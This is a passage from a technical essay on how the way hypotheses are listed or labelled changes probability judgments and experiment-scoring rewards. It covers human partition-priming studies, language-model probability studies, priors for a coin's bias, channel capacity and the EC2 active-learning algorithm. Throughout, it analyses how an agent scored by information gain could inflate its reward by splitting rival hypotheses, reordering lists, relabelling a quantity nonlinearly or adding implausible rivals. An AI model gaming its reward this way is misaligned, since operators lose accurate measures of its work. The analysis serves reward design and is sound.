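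| The applicant gets a job offer | 50% / 10% | 70% / 50% | 60% / 48% | under 0.001 |
| Share betting on IBM | 50% / 3% | n/a | 21% / 24% | 0.415 |

The effect did not replicate for either question about the stock market. The lacrosse result is fragile, since a comparison of means found no significant difference (p = 0.075). Most of the effects were also smaller than in 2003. For the Sunday question, the gap between the groups was a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with an estimated 0.55 in the original study. Only the job question's effect was about its original size.

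Ding and Feldman decided beforehand that three successful studies out of four would count as a successful replication. They had not decided how to treat a study with three questions, and settled on two out of three after seeing the data. They call their replication "mostly successful", while FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. The evidence still looks fairly good for stated probabilities but is weak for choices. The original betting result was borderline, although the replication also dropped the real payouts that some participants received in 2003.

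The stock question may have failed because people thought of thirty stocks regardless of the wording. About 41% of each group gave an answer of 8% or less. People can use a different partition from the one the wording suggests. Even on the Sunday question, 34% of people who saw the two-way wording answered close to 1/7, and only 19% answered close to 1/2.

Ding and Feldman also asked for the probability that each event would not happen. In all but one combination of question and wording, the two answers added up to about 100% on average. Checking that someone's answers to one wording are consistent with one another will therefore usually miss this effect, which is visible only when the same event appears in two different partitions.

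### Experts and ranges

Decision analysts often draw up a list of events and ask an expert for the probability of each. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, ran five studies of this procedure and found that the answers lean towards a uniform distribution over whatever events are listed. The bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but it did not disappear with training in probability assessment, and top experts in decision analysis showed it too.

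Fox and Clemen's work builds on experiments with fault trees, diagrams that list the ways in which something can go wrong. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. When the researchers removed some branches, people moved too little of those branches' probability to "all other problems". People may forget causes that aren't listed, find the categories ambiguous, or guess what the experimenter wants. Fox and Clemen conclude that these explanations cannot fully account for partition dependence.

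*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) reports two studies in which untrained judges gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. These bounds also shifted with the partition. When the suggested partition conflicted with the correct one, some judges widened their range to cover both, as someone unsure whether to count two possibilities or seven might answer "between 1/7 and 1/2". This reports the conflict honestly, but it leaves a scorer who measures rewards in bits with a range of rewards. If A's probability lies between 1/17 and 1/2, confirming A is worth between 1 and 4.09 bits.

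### Starting from equal shares and adjusting too little

Fox and Clemen suggest that a typical assessor starts by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjusts for what they believe, but not far enough. The simplest formula for this is

p = w/K + (1 − w) × belief

where K is the number of events on the list, "belief" is the probability the assessor would give if the list had no influence, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the equal share. A uniform prior has w = 1, and someone unaffected by the list has w = 0.

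Suppose an assessor of the yeast culture has a belief in A of 1/2 and a w of 0.4. If the list contains only A and B, p(A) = 0.4/2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, which matches the belief. If it contains A and sixteen contaminants, p(A) = 0.4/17 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.32. If growth then resumes and A becomes certain, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is log2(1/0.32), or about 1.63 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two-option list.

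However long the list grows, p(A) cannot fall below 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so this reward cannot exceed 1.74 bits. With a uniform prior, the reward would have no upper limit. The realised entropy drop is not capped even for this assessor. If the assessor believes the contaminants are equally probable, the drop is 3.61 bits with seventeen entries and keeps rising as the agent adds more.

We can roughly estimate w from Ding and Feldman's results by dividing the difference between the groups' mean answers by the difference between the equal shares. This gives 0.15 for the Sunday question, 0.08 for lacrosse, 0.04 for the IBM stock, 0.47 for the weekday question and 0.31 for the job offer. These are probably underestimates where many people in the two-way group were already thinking of the longer list. Still, 0.4 is towards the high end. With w = 0.15, the reward for confirming A after the split would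 be 1.2 bits.

It also isn't clear that w stays the same as a list gets longer. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a model of how people produce probability judgments, explains the pull towards 1/K with a prior that gives the same weight to each option. People combine this prior with samples they draw in their heads. The more someone knows, the more samples they have and the weaker the pull, which fits the finding about domain knowledge. In its usual form, such a prior gives

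p = (n + α) / (N + K × α)

where N is the number of samples, n is the number that favour the option, and α is the weight the prior gives to each option. Suppose that half the samples favour A and α is N/3. With two options, this is the same as w = 0.4. But if α stays fixed while the list grows to seventeen, w rises to 0.85 and p(A) falls to 0.125, so confirming A pays 3 bits. The reward then has no ceiling. The wording experiments can't tell these two versions apart, because each question compares only two partitions.

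Partitions also affect how people revise their probabilities. According to Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, people typically divide the possibilities into interchangeable events, cross out those that new information excludes, and count what is left. In the yeast example, someone who did this would raise A from 1/17 to 1/9 after a test ruled out eight contaminants. Under a conserved prior with equal shares, the same test raises A from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone who counts entries is therefore likely to misjudge both A's initial probability and how much the test should change it.

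### Language models and the options in front of them

If an AI system scores its own experiments, the probabilities come from a model instead of the assessor. Several papers from 2026 examine whether such probabilities depend on the list of options shown, but none repeats the Sunday experiment.

The closest study is *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, by Noh, Hong and Kang (2026). They tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images with a probability for each option. They asked each question normally, then again with some of the options merged into a single "X or Y". Across 3,427 merged options, the smallest model gave the merged option an average of 11.5 percentage points less than the sum of its members' probabilities. The gap was 5.4 points in the largest model. In other words, dividing an option into its members raises its total probability, as it does with people.

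The insufficient-adjustment formula predicts this direction, since two separate entries get two equal shares and a merged entry gets only one, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In one example, the smallest model gave 0.98 to the correct answer, that a guitar was to the upper left of a dog. When Noh and colleagues merged "upper left" with "bottom right", leaving two options, the merged one received 0.31. A pull towards an equal split would not have taken it below 0.5. In 31% of cases the merged option received at least 5 points less than its most probable member, and its strength was closer to the average of its members' strengths than to their sum. Part of the problem may be that "upper left or bottom right" is an odd way to describe a position, whereas "a contaminant" is a natural description of copper or zinc.

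Training models on the correct answers raised accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%, but the shortfall grew to 12.3 points. Noh and colleagues got better results by training the model on regrouped versions of each question, with the target for a merged option equal to the sum of the targets for its members. This reduced the average discrepancy between the regrouped and original answers from 14.8 to 5.8 points, with no loss of accuracy. They also point out that software could put only the original question to the model and add up the answers, provided that it has a record of which options belong together. A scorer needs the same record to conserve a rival's prior when the rival is split into variants.

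Other results fit the human pattern less well. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, about 160 items with three possible labels each. When they asked about each label separately, the three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Li and colleagues describe a tendency to agree too readily with statements about single labels. A pull towards 1/2 on each yes/no question would also have raised the total, but it should have lowered the probability of "the label is not X" from 2/3 towards 1/2, and the average for those statements works out at about 0.67. The general-purpose model they tested, Qwen3.8-27B, did not show this excess. Spelling out a hypothesis as "either X or Y" did not raise its probability in either system, although psychologists have found that it does in people.

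An option's position in the list also matters. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models put an increasing share of their probability on the options near the top as the list grew, rather than spreading it evenly. If the same holds for lists of hypotheses, an agent could lower A's starting probability by moving A further down, and so earn a larger reward for confirming it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about the importance of family. Removing the option "not at all important", which had attracted very little probability, might reduce "very important" from 84% to 75%. The formula would not predict this fall, because equal shares are larger in a shorter list.

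At least one group of developers expects models to default to equal probabilities. *AlphaBet* (2026), a forecasting system, prompts its model to let the evidence pull its answer away from "a reflexive uniform split". This is not a measurement of how models behave, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume they avoid the problem.

### Are some lists better than others?

A defender of the principle of indifference can reply that its failures come from bad lists of options. The seven days of the week are alike in every respect that the question mentions, while "Sunday" and "not Sunday" are not. On this view, 1/7 is a reasonable starting point and 1/2 is a mistake. Many people apparently agree, since they answered close to 1/7 even with the two-way wording. Ding and Feldman similarly suggest that the many-way answers may be more common because they fit probability theory better.

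For hypotheses, this reply most naturally means assigning probability according to causes. Suppose every contaminant could reach the flask only if the same seal failed. The sixteen variants should then share the probability of that failure, as they do under a conserved prior. But if copper and zinc arrive through separate pipes, each pipe is a separate way for the culture to be poisoned. An assessor who had thought of only one pipe has good reason to raise the probability of B on hearing about the other.

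This seems right, but it doesn't justify going back to equal shares. How far B should rise depends on how often the pipes leak, which we can't learn by counting them. Causes can also be divided more finely, and the experts may disagree about where to stop. Smithson (2009), in *How Many Alternatives?*, questions whether there is a single privileged and complete partition. In prediction and diagnosis, people often have grounds to dispute the partition, or don't yet know all the possibilities. He also considers letting a rational agent's preferences determine the partition. That could help an operator decide which distinctions to pay for, but it wouldn't settle how probable each entry is.

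Following the list can also be reasonable. When a colleague writes down sixteen contaminants, she presumably considers each one worth mentioning, so it makes sense to take the possibility of a contaminant somewhat more seriously. This inference depends on her having no other reason to make the list long. An agent that earns more when A starts out less probable has such a reason, so the length of its list is poor evidence about what is in the flask.

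## The unknown bias of a coin: dividing a continuous range

The contaminants in the yeast example were separate substances, but many scientific hypotheses are values of a continuous quantity, such as a reaction rate or a mass. Whoever lists these hypotheses also decides where one ends and the next begins. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability p. Since p can be any number from 0 to 1, an agent can divide that range into as many rival hypotheses as it likes. The coin figures below follow from the definitions of the scores, except those attributed to a named paper.

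### What one toss is worth

If we know p, the result of a toss still has an entropy of

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

The expected information gain of one toss is the entropy of the result before we know p, minus the average of H(p) over the prior:

EIG = H(average p) − average of H(p)

Under a uniform prior on p, the average p is 1/2 and the first term is 1 bit. For the second term, the integral of −p ln p from 0 to 1 is 1/4, and the tails half of the formula adds another 1/4. The second term is then 1/2 in natural logarithms, or 0.5/ln 2 = 0.72 bits. The toss is worth 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

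The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior in 1946. For a coin, its density is 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), which is higher near 0 and 1 than in the middle. The average of H(p) under this prior is 2 − 1/ln 2 = 0.56 bits, so the same toss is worth 0.44 bits. If the prior instead puts half the probability on p = 0 and half on p = 1, one toss reveals p and is worth a full bit.

| Prior | Probability that p is below 0.1 | Average entropy of a toss once we know p (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
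|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on p | 10% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Jeffreys | 20% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Half on p = 0, half on p = 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |

Cutting the range into pieces of equal width does little harm. Suppose p has a uniform prior and the agent earns a reward for learning which piece contains p. A toss is worth 0.19 bits with two pieces, 0.25 with four and 0.27 with ten, and its value never exceeds 0.28 however many pieces there are. Each piece has a probability proportional to its width, which is the continuous version of a conserved prior.

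If every piece gets the same probability, an agent that chooses the widths can inflate the reward for a toss. Suppose the agent leaves the range from 0.1 to 0.9 as one piece and cuts each end into ten pieces of width 0.01, for a total of 21. If probability is proportional to width, a toss yields an expected 0.15 bits. If each piece gets probability 1/21, a toss yields an expected 0.69 bits, because the narrow pieces hold 95% of the probability and a toss easily distinguishes coins that almost always land heads from coins that almost never do.

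### The cube factory

Even if a scorer insists on pieces of equal width, the division depends on which quantity we measure. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this point in 1989 with a factory that produces cubes. In the version in Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference*, the sides are between 0 and 2 cm long, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm. If side length is uniformly distributed, the answer is 1/2. But the volume lies between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a 1 cm side has a volume of 1, so if volume is uniformly distributed, the answer is 1/8. The University of Leeds' *Justified belief and possible worlds* also considers the area of a face, which here ranges from 0 to 4 square centimetres. If area is uniformly distributed, the answer is 1/4.

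The same thing happens with the coin. Someone might describe it by the chance of two heads in a row, s = p², and consider every value of s equally likely. The probability that p is below 1/2 is then only 1/4, and one toss is worth 0.20 bits instead of 0.28.

Not everyone thinks such cases refute the principle of indifference. According to *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space*, the answer depends on whether some set of constraints could make different descriptions of the same events agree. Nobody has proved that such a set exists or that none can. In the meantime, a designer who asks for "a uniform prior" over a continuous range still has to say which quantity it is uniform in.

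### The same coin under another label

Suppose the designer chooses a uniform prior on p. A colleague can work with s = p² instead without changing anything, as long as she converts the probabilities too. For example, s is below 1/4 exactly when p is below 1/2, so both have probability 1/2. The mutual information between coin and toss stays at 0.28 bits, because every coin keeps its prior probability and its predictions.

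The entropy of the hypotheses does change. For a quantity with density f, the usual substitute for Shannon entropy is the differential entropy, −∫ f(x) log2 f(x) dx. It is 0 bits when p is uniform between 0 and 1. If we write p as a percentage, the density is 1/100 over a range of 100 and the entropy is log2(100) = 6.64 bits, although our knowledge of the coin hasn't changed.

A change of units adds the same constant before and after the toss, so it cancels out of the entropy drop. A nonlinear label such as p² does not cancel. For a label s = g(p), where g always increases,

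entropy of s = entropy of p + average of log2 g′(p)

and the average uses the prior before the toss but the posterior after it. By Bayes' rule, the uniform density becomes 2p after heads and 2(1 − p) after tails. Measured in p, entropy falls by 0.28 bits either way. Measured in s, it starts at −0.44 bits, rises to 0 after heads and falls to −1.44 after tails.

| Score for one toss (bits) | Heads | Tails | Average |
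|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy drop, coin described by p | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Entropy drop, coin described by p² | −0.44 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Entropy drop, coin described by p¹⁰ | −6.21 | 6.77 | 0.28 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, any of these | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

As with the split yeast list, the changes cancel on average. But an agent that thinks tails even slightly more likely than the scorer does can expect to gain by describing the coin as "the chance of ten heads in a row". If it thinks heads more likely than the scorer does, it can use the chance of ten tails in a row. The longer the run it chooses, the larger the reward, and there is no limit on the length. So an agent can inflate the realised entropy drop without adding any hypotheses to the list.

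The divergence avoids this problem because it uses the ratio of the posterior density to the prior density at each point. Relabeling the points multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

### Counting only the coins that tosses can tell apart

A fixed prior on p makes some of the scores consistent, but we still need a reason to spread probability over p rather than some other quantity. One proposal is to count hypotheses by whether data can distinguish them. Balasubramanian (1997), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics on The Space of Probability Distributions*, argues that equal weight should go to distributions of outcomes, not to parameter values, since nearby values can predict almost the same data.

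Balasubramanian asks how well someone could guess which of two distributions produced N observations. By Stein's lemma, the probability of error shrinks exponentially with N, at a rate equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Around any distribution there is therefore a region in which the divergence is too small for N observations to reliably tell its members apart. He covers the parameter range with as few of these regions as possible and gives each the same weight. As N grows, the resulting prior approaches the Jeffreys prior.

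The share of heads in 100 tosses estimates a coin's probability of heads, p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/100). This is 0.05 for a fair coin and about 0.01 for a coin with p = 0.01, so a short stretch of the range near 0.01 holds about five times as many distinguishable values of p as an equally wide stretch near 0.5. The whole range from 0 to 1 is π√100, or about 31, standard errors long when each part is measured by the standard error there.

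In general, the Jeffreys density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameter. Fisher information measures how quickly the predictions change as the parameter changes, and for one toss it is 1/(p(1 − p)). If we describe the coin's bias with a different parameter, the standard errors rescale to match, so the prior still gives each range of biases the same probability. The prior is uniform in the angle θ defined by p = sin² θ.

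*Counting probability distributions* (Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt, 2000) measures an explanation's complexity using the geometry of the space of distributions. A companion paper, *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition* (Myung, Pitt and colleagues), applies the idea to two models of how people combine information from different sources, such as sight and hearing. The models have the same number of parameters, but one can describe about 6,248 distinguishable distributions for every one that the other can.

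Myung and colleagues generated data from the less flexible model in samples of 20 observations. Two standard criteria that penalise only the number of parameters chose the wrong model 51% of the time, while a criterion that also used the count of distributions never did. When the data came from the more flexible model, the new criterion was wrong 11% of the time and the standard ones never were. With 150 observations per sample, the new criterion made no errors with data from either model.

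These counts divide probability only within each model. The two models start out equally probable, so listing one of them twice still changes the result. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) extends the count across models. Its "generalized principle of indifference" gives a set of indistinguishable models the same total weight as a single distinguishable one, which is what a scorer would want for exact copies.

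They were trying to solve a different problem, which arises when a parameter can take any value on an infinite range. Spreading the prior probability evenly over that range leaves almost none on the values that fit the data, so the simplest model gets the highest probability however badly it fits. In their simulation with five models, the conventional uninformative prior gave a probability of 1 to a normal distribution without free parameters, whichever model had produced the data. With their own prior, the model that had produced the data was the most probable.

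The drawback is that the prior depends on sample size. Under the large-sample formula, "a coin of unknown bias" has about 4.6 times the prior weight of "a fair coin" in an experiment of 100 tosses, and about 46 times the weight in one of 10,000. An agent that proposes the experiment can therefore make the fair coin less probable by planning more tosses.

### When the data run out

The Jeffreys prior can also give too much weight to near-copies. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) points out that this prior comes from the limit of infinitely many observations, in which even the smallest difference becomes visible. In one of the paper's examples, an experiment can resolve one parameter over a range of 50 standard deviations. The model also has n other parameters, which together never move the predictions by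 more than about one standard deviation. The Jeffreys prior gives the lower half of the visible parameter's range a probability of (1/2)^(n+1), rather than the 1/2 we might expect, because the near-copies are concentrated at the upper end and each adds weight there. The lower half's probability is 25% with one barely visible parameter and 0.1% with nine.

Mattingly and colleagues instead choose the prior that maximises the mutual information for the experiment as it will be run. For one toss of a coin, this prior puts half its weight on p = 0 and half on p = 1, and the toss is worth exactly 1 bit. For two tosses, the maximum is 1.09 bits, with about 44% of the weight on each end and 12% on p = 1/2. As the number of tosses grows, the prior puts weight on more points between the ends and gradually approaches the Jeffreys prior.

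Optimal priors almost always consist of separate points like these. With K points, the mutual information is at most log2(K), and it reaches that limit only if the experiment can tell the points apart perfectly.

Their most realistic example is a radioactive source that contains equal amounts of two isotopes with unknown decay rates. The experimenter measures the radiation at two times. With very noisy measurements, the optimal prior has only two points: neither isotope decays, or both decay immediately. With less noise, new points appear first where the two rates are equal, which amounts to a simpler model with a single rate. Pairs of clearly different rates appear only when the noise is much lower. Distinguishing two rates instead of one takes very roughly fifty times as many repetitions, which they compare to the difference between a week's data and a year's. Adding a third and a fourth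 isotope to the model leaves the single-rate version with a similar weight. This prior is therefore much less sensitive than the Jeffreys prior to variants that the experiment can barely separate.

This prior is odd as a belief, since it very probably gives the true value no weight. Mattingly and colleagues accept this because they want a model with the right amount of detail for the data. They also accept that a second experiment may require a new prior, in which case the final probabilities no longer follow from the original ones by Bayes' rule.

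### Channel capacity as a reward

In information theory, the channel capacity is the largest mutual information over all priors. Here the channel is the experiment, and its outcome is a noisy signal of which hypothesis is true. A designer could use capacity as the discrimination reward without choosing a prior.

Exact copies of a hypothesis leave the capacity unchanged. When B is split into sixteen contaminants with identical predictions, any prior over the seventeen hypotheses gives the same mutual information as a prior over A and B in which B has the contaminants' total probability. The maximum mutual information is therefore the same for both lists. The error-free nutrient test has a capacity of 1 bit with one contaminant or sixteen, and a test that errs one time in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits in both cases. For experiments with only two possible results, near-copies also leave the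 capacity unchanged if their predictions lie between those of hypotheses already on the list.

Rewarding capacity removes the incentive to split because it gives every agent, from the start, the maximum it could reach by copying hypotheses. Under a uniform prior over the list, an agent can copy hypotheses until their total probabilities are close to any proportions it wants, so the capacity is the highest expected gain it can reach this way. In the earlier example with ten hypotheses, copying the minority view raised the expected gain to the capacity.

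The main objection to capacity is that it ignores how probable anyone thinks each hypothesis is. Suppose a coin comes from a bank, and every hypothesis on the list puts p between 0.49 and 0.51. The capacity of one toss is 0.0003 bits. The agent then adds two hypotheses, that the coin has two heads and that it has two tails, and the capacity rises to 1 bit. If the scorer gives each of these a probability of one in a thousand, the expected information gain is only 0.002 bits. An agent rewarded by capacity can therefore get the full reward by adding implausible rivals.

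Capacity also doesn't fall as evidence comes in. Once the nutrient test has settled whether A or B is true, repeating it gives no new information, but its capacity is still 1 bit. The designer could remove refuted hypotheses from the list after each test, or reward the capacity of the whole series of tests, which stays at 1 bit however many times the agent repeats the nutrient test. With noisy tests, though, removing hypotheses requires a threshold for calling them refuted, which makes the reward depend on the prior again.

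Capacity can also be used more modestly, as a check. No prior gives a test an expected gain above its capacity, which is 1 bit for a coin toss. If an agent averages more than 1 bit per toss over many coins, either the score is faulty or the scorer's prior is badly wrong.

### Which experiments may the agent run?

All these ways of counting depend on a particular experiment. If an instrument has the same error at every reading, its Fisher information is constant and the Jeffreys prior is uniform in the quantity it measures. With a ruler whose error is constant, the probability of a small cube in the cube factory problem is therefore 1/2. With scales whose error is constant, it is 1/8 if all the cubes are made of the same material, because weight is then proportional to volume. This resolves the paradox for someone who has already chosen an instrument, but it seems strange that the probability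 of a small cube should depend on whether we plan to measure it or weigh it.

When an agent designs its own experiments, its choice of instrument also determines which hypotheses count as copies. Coins with p = 0.50 and p = 0.51 are nearly indistinguishable in ten tosses, but 100,000 tosses separate them almost perfectly and raise the capacity to nearly 1 bit. The copper and zinc hypotheses are exact copies if the agent may only add the nutrient. If it may also order a chemical assay that identifies every contaminant, all seventeen hypotheses become fully distinguishable, and the capacity of the combined tests is log2(17) = 4.09 bits. A designer who wants the reward to cover only A versus B must therefore either fix the permitted experiments and the number of repetitions before the agent writes its list, or score by class.

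## Four theories of risky choice: scoring theories, not their variants

Scoring by class requires a way to choose experiments that tell the classes apart, even if the variants within each class stay unresolved. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) designed algorithms for this problem in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* and used one to find out which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles. Each theory assigns a value to each gamble, and people who follow the theory tend to choose the gamble with the higher value.

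- Expected value uses the average payoff and has no parameters.
- Prospect theory gives losses more weight than gains and distorts probabilities. It has three parameters, for risk aversion, loss aversion and the distortion of probabilities.
- Mean-variance-skewness theory combines the average payoff, its spread and its lopsidedness, each with its own weight.
- Constant relative risk aversion has one parameter, which sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal.

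A test is a choice between two lotteries with possible payoffs of −10, 0 and 10 dollars. Suppose the first lottery wins $10 with a probability of 0.5 and loses $10 with a probability of 0.4, while the second wins or loses $10 with a probability of 0.1 each. Otherwise they pay nothing. In the paper's simulations, a person chooses the first lottery with probability

1 / (1 + e^(U2 − U1))

where U1 and U2 are the values that the person's theory assigns to the two lotteries. Their expected values are $1 and $0, so someone who follows expected value chooses the first lottery 73% of the time. With the paper's standard parameters, someone who follows prospect theory chooses it only 13% of the time, because the larger chance of a loss weighs more heavily.

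### How parameters split a theory

In one set of simulations, each parameter could take three values. Loss aversion, for example, ranged from 2.1 to 2.3. A theory with three parameters then has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 variants.

| Theory | Parameters | Variants | Prior if theories are equally probable | Prior if variants are equally probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0 | 1 | 25% | 1.7% |
| Prospect theory | 3 | 27 | 25% | 46.6% |
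| Mean-variance-skewness | 3 | 27 | 25% | 46.6% |
| Constant relative risk aversion | 1 | 3 | 25% | 5.2% |

The list has 58 entries, so a uniform prior over variants gives expected value a probability of 1/58 instead of 1/4, even though nobody split a theory to gain a reward. A finer grid would lower the probability further, to 1/256 with five values per parameter.

Golovin and colleagues drew a theory at random and then drew its parameter values, so their prior was conserved. The variants are also near-copies. In the lottery test above, all 27 variants of prospect theory give a probability between 7% and 18% of choosing the first lottery.

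### Eliminating variants can waste tests

Golovin and colleagues call the general task the equivalence class determination problem. We start with a list of hypotheses, a prior and a division of the hypotheses into classes. Each test has a cost, and for now we assume that each hypothesis predicts every test's result with certainty. The goal is to minimize the average cost of testing until all the hypotheses that fit the results belong to one class.

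If each class contains only one hypothesis, a simple method called generalised binary search works well. At each step, it runs the test that eliminates the most prior probability on average, relative to the test's cost. This criterion resembles the elimination count but gives less weight to improbable hypotheses.

Generalised binary search can need far more tests than necessary when classes contain several hypotheses. Suppose there are 100 equally probable hypotheses, of which the first 99 form one class and the last forms the other. There are also 100 tests, and each comes out positive only if the hypothesis with the same number is true. Test 100 alone identifies the correct class. But every test eliminates the same amount of probability on average, so the method does not favour test 100. If it works through the tests in order, it needs about 50 on average, or n/2 for n hypotheses. If it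 breaks ties at random, it still needs about 34.

Scoring tests by information gain about the class avoids this mistake. Test 100 has an expected gain of 0.08 bits and every other test has about 0.0001 bits, so an agent that maximises this score runs test 100 first.

### Tests that are useful only together

Even so, choosing the test with the largest expected information gain about the class can be a poor strategy. Golovin and colleagues constructed a problem to prove this. Suppose there are 1,024 equally probable theories, numbered in binary with ten digits, and each has two equally probable variants, "plain" and "reversed". Ten of the available tests each give a different digit of the true theory's number, but the digit is wrong if the reversed variant is true. Another test shows which variant is true. An agent can always identify the theory with these eleven tests.

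None of the eleven tests provides any information about the theory when run first. Each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever theory is true, because the true variant may be plain or reversed. Another 1,024 slower tests each check a single theory. Each has an expected gain of only 0.01 bits, but this is more than any of the eleven offers at first, so an agent that maximises information gain checks the theories one at a time. It needs about 512 tests on average. For n hypotheses, the ratio of the number of tests this strategy needs to the minimum possible grows in proportion to n/log n.

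The proof covers every method that chooses one test at a time and scores it only by its effect on the class probabilities. One such method uses the value of information, choosing the test that most reduces the expected loss from a wrong decision. Eliminating the reversed variants makes every digit test informative, but these methods assign it no value because it leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

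### Cutting edges between classes

Golovin and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called EC2, for "equivalence class edge cutting". It draws an edge between every two hypotheses in different classes and weights the edge by the product of their prior probabilities. Hypotheses in the same class have no edge between them. A result that eliminates a hypothesis cuts all of that hypothesis's edges. EC2 chooses the test that cuts the most weight on average, relative to its cost, and stops when no edges remain.

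In the coded example, the test for plain or reversed eliminates one variant of every theory. This cuts 75% of the weight, compared with an average of about 0.3% for a test that checks a single theory. The digit tests also cut 75% at first, so EC2 takes the fast route and finishes in eleven tests.

Like the weights in Box and Hill's criterion, these handle exact copies correctly if the prior is conserved. In the yeast example, A has a probability of 1/2 and n contaminants share the other 1/2, so the n edges from A to the contaminants have a total weight of

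n × 1/2 × 1/(2n) = 1/4

for any n. The nutrient test cuts all of this weight whether growth resumes or not. (The paper's formula for the total gives 1/2, because it counts each pair twice.)

If an operator used EC2's score as a reward, the total weight would also limit an agent's earnings over a whole series of tests to 1/4. Unlike expected information gain over the full list, EC2 gives no reward for identifying the contaminant once A has been ruled out.

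The reward for an individual test is less reliable. Suppose the list also records the day of the week on which someone filled the flask, so that A and B each become seven equally probable hypotheses. There are now 49 edges between A and B, each weighted 1/14 × 1/14, and the total is still 1/4. Looking up the day in the laboratory's logbook removes all but one of these edges, so the agent collects 98% of the available reward for checking the date, even though A and B are still equally probable.

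A second algorithm from the same paper, EffECXtive, does not have this problem. It scores a test by the expected fall in logical entropy, 1 − Σ p². Splitting changed that score when it was computed over variants, but EffECXtive first sums the variants' probabilities within each theory. The logbook then scores 0, and the nutrient test scores 0.5 however many contaminants or days are listed. However, EffECXtive scores tests only by their effect on the theories' total probabilities, so the proof about the coded example also applies to it, and it too would check the 1,024 theories one at a time.

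If an operator rewards an agent after each test, a reward based only on the class probabilities ignores useful preparation. EC2 rewards preparation, but it also rewards learning irrelevant details. Rewarding the agent once at the end, for the total change in the class probabilities, avoids both problems. In the coded example, the agent would then receive 10 bits for identifying the theory whether it used 11 tests or 512, so the operator would also have to penalize each test. The agent would have to learn from a single delayed reward which of its tests had been useful.

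### A guarantee that weakens as variants shrink

Golovin and colleagues also derived a limit on EC2's average cost, which they put at no more than

2 ln(1/p_min) + 1

times the cost of the best possible strategy. Here p_min is the prior probability of the least probable hypothesis on the list. For A and B alone the limit is 2.4 times the optimum. With sixteen contaminants p_min falls to 1/32 and the limit rises to 7.9, and with 1,024 contaminants it is 16.2. EC2's actual performance in this example doesn't get worse, since it still needs only the nutrient test. Splitting weakens the guarantee even when it causes no extra work.

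The guarantee relied on a general theorem about algorithms that choose one step at a time, and in 2017 other researchers pointed out an error in its proof. A corrected version squared the logarithmic factor, but *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) disproved that version. In its counterexample, which has only four available steps, the corrected theorem implies that the algorithm matches the optimum, but the algorithm's cost is at least 1.15 times the optimal cost. The counterexample isn't an EC2 problem, so it doesn't show that EC2 ever exceeds the 2010 limit.

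*Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) proves a replacement theorem. For EC2, it gives a limit of 4 × (1 + 2 ln(1/p_min)), which is 9.5 for A and B alone and 32 with sixteen contaminants. *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (Navidi, Kambadur and Nagarajan, 2016) presents a different algorithm, whose limit depends on the number of hypotheses rather than the smallest probability. A single very improbable variant therefore raises this limit less, but the limit still grows as variants are added.

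### Simulated choosers and eleven real ones

Golovin and colleagues tested EffECXtive instead of EC2 on the four theories because noisy answers give EC2 too many hypotheses to list. EC2 treats each possible pattern of answers as a separate hypothesis, and thirty tests with two possible answers each have more than a billion patterns.

They compared six ways of choosing tests. With 1,000 simulated people and fixed parameters, EffECXtive identified the right theory most accurately, followed by information gain and random choice. Generalised binary search, value of information and uncertainty sampling all did significantly worse than random choice. The result for uncertainty sampling is unsurprising, because it picks the test whose result is hardest to predict. If all the theories value two lotteries about equally, the choice between them is close to a coin toss, which is hard to predict but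 uninformative about which theory is right.

With fixed parameters, each theory has only one variant, so this comparison doesn't show how splitting affects the methods. The next comparison, with 500 simulated people, used three values per parameter. EffECXtive and information gain both beat random choice by a wide margin, but this time information gain did slightly better. Golovin and colleagues suggest that the wider range of parameters made some theories hard to tell apart. EffECXtive assumes that running all the tests would identify the theory with certainty, which may no longer have been true. The results therefore give no reason to prefer EffECXtive to information gain when theories have variants.

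A later study, *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016), compares scoring theories with scoring variants more directly, using six theories of risky choice and about 16,000 possible tests. One method chose tests to reduce uncertainty about the variants, and over 1,000 trials it was much worse than the best methods at identifying the theory. Chen and colleagues explain that this method reduced uncertainty about the wrong quantity.

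Golovin and colleagues also ran an experiment with 11 people. Each person answered 30 tests that EffECXtive chose in real time, and was paid based on one of the answers. They report that expected value best described "7 out of 10" people, prospect theory two, mean-variance-skewness one and constant relative risk aversion one. These counts add up to 11, so the "10" is probably a slip. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small to support broad conclusions about people in general.

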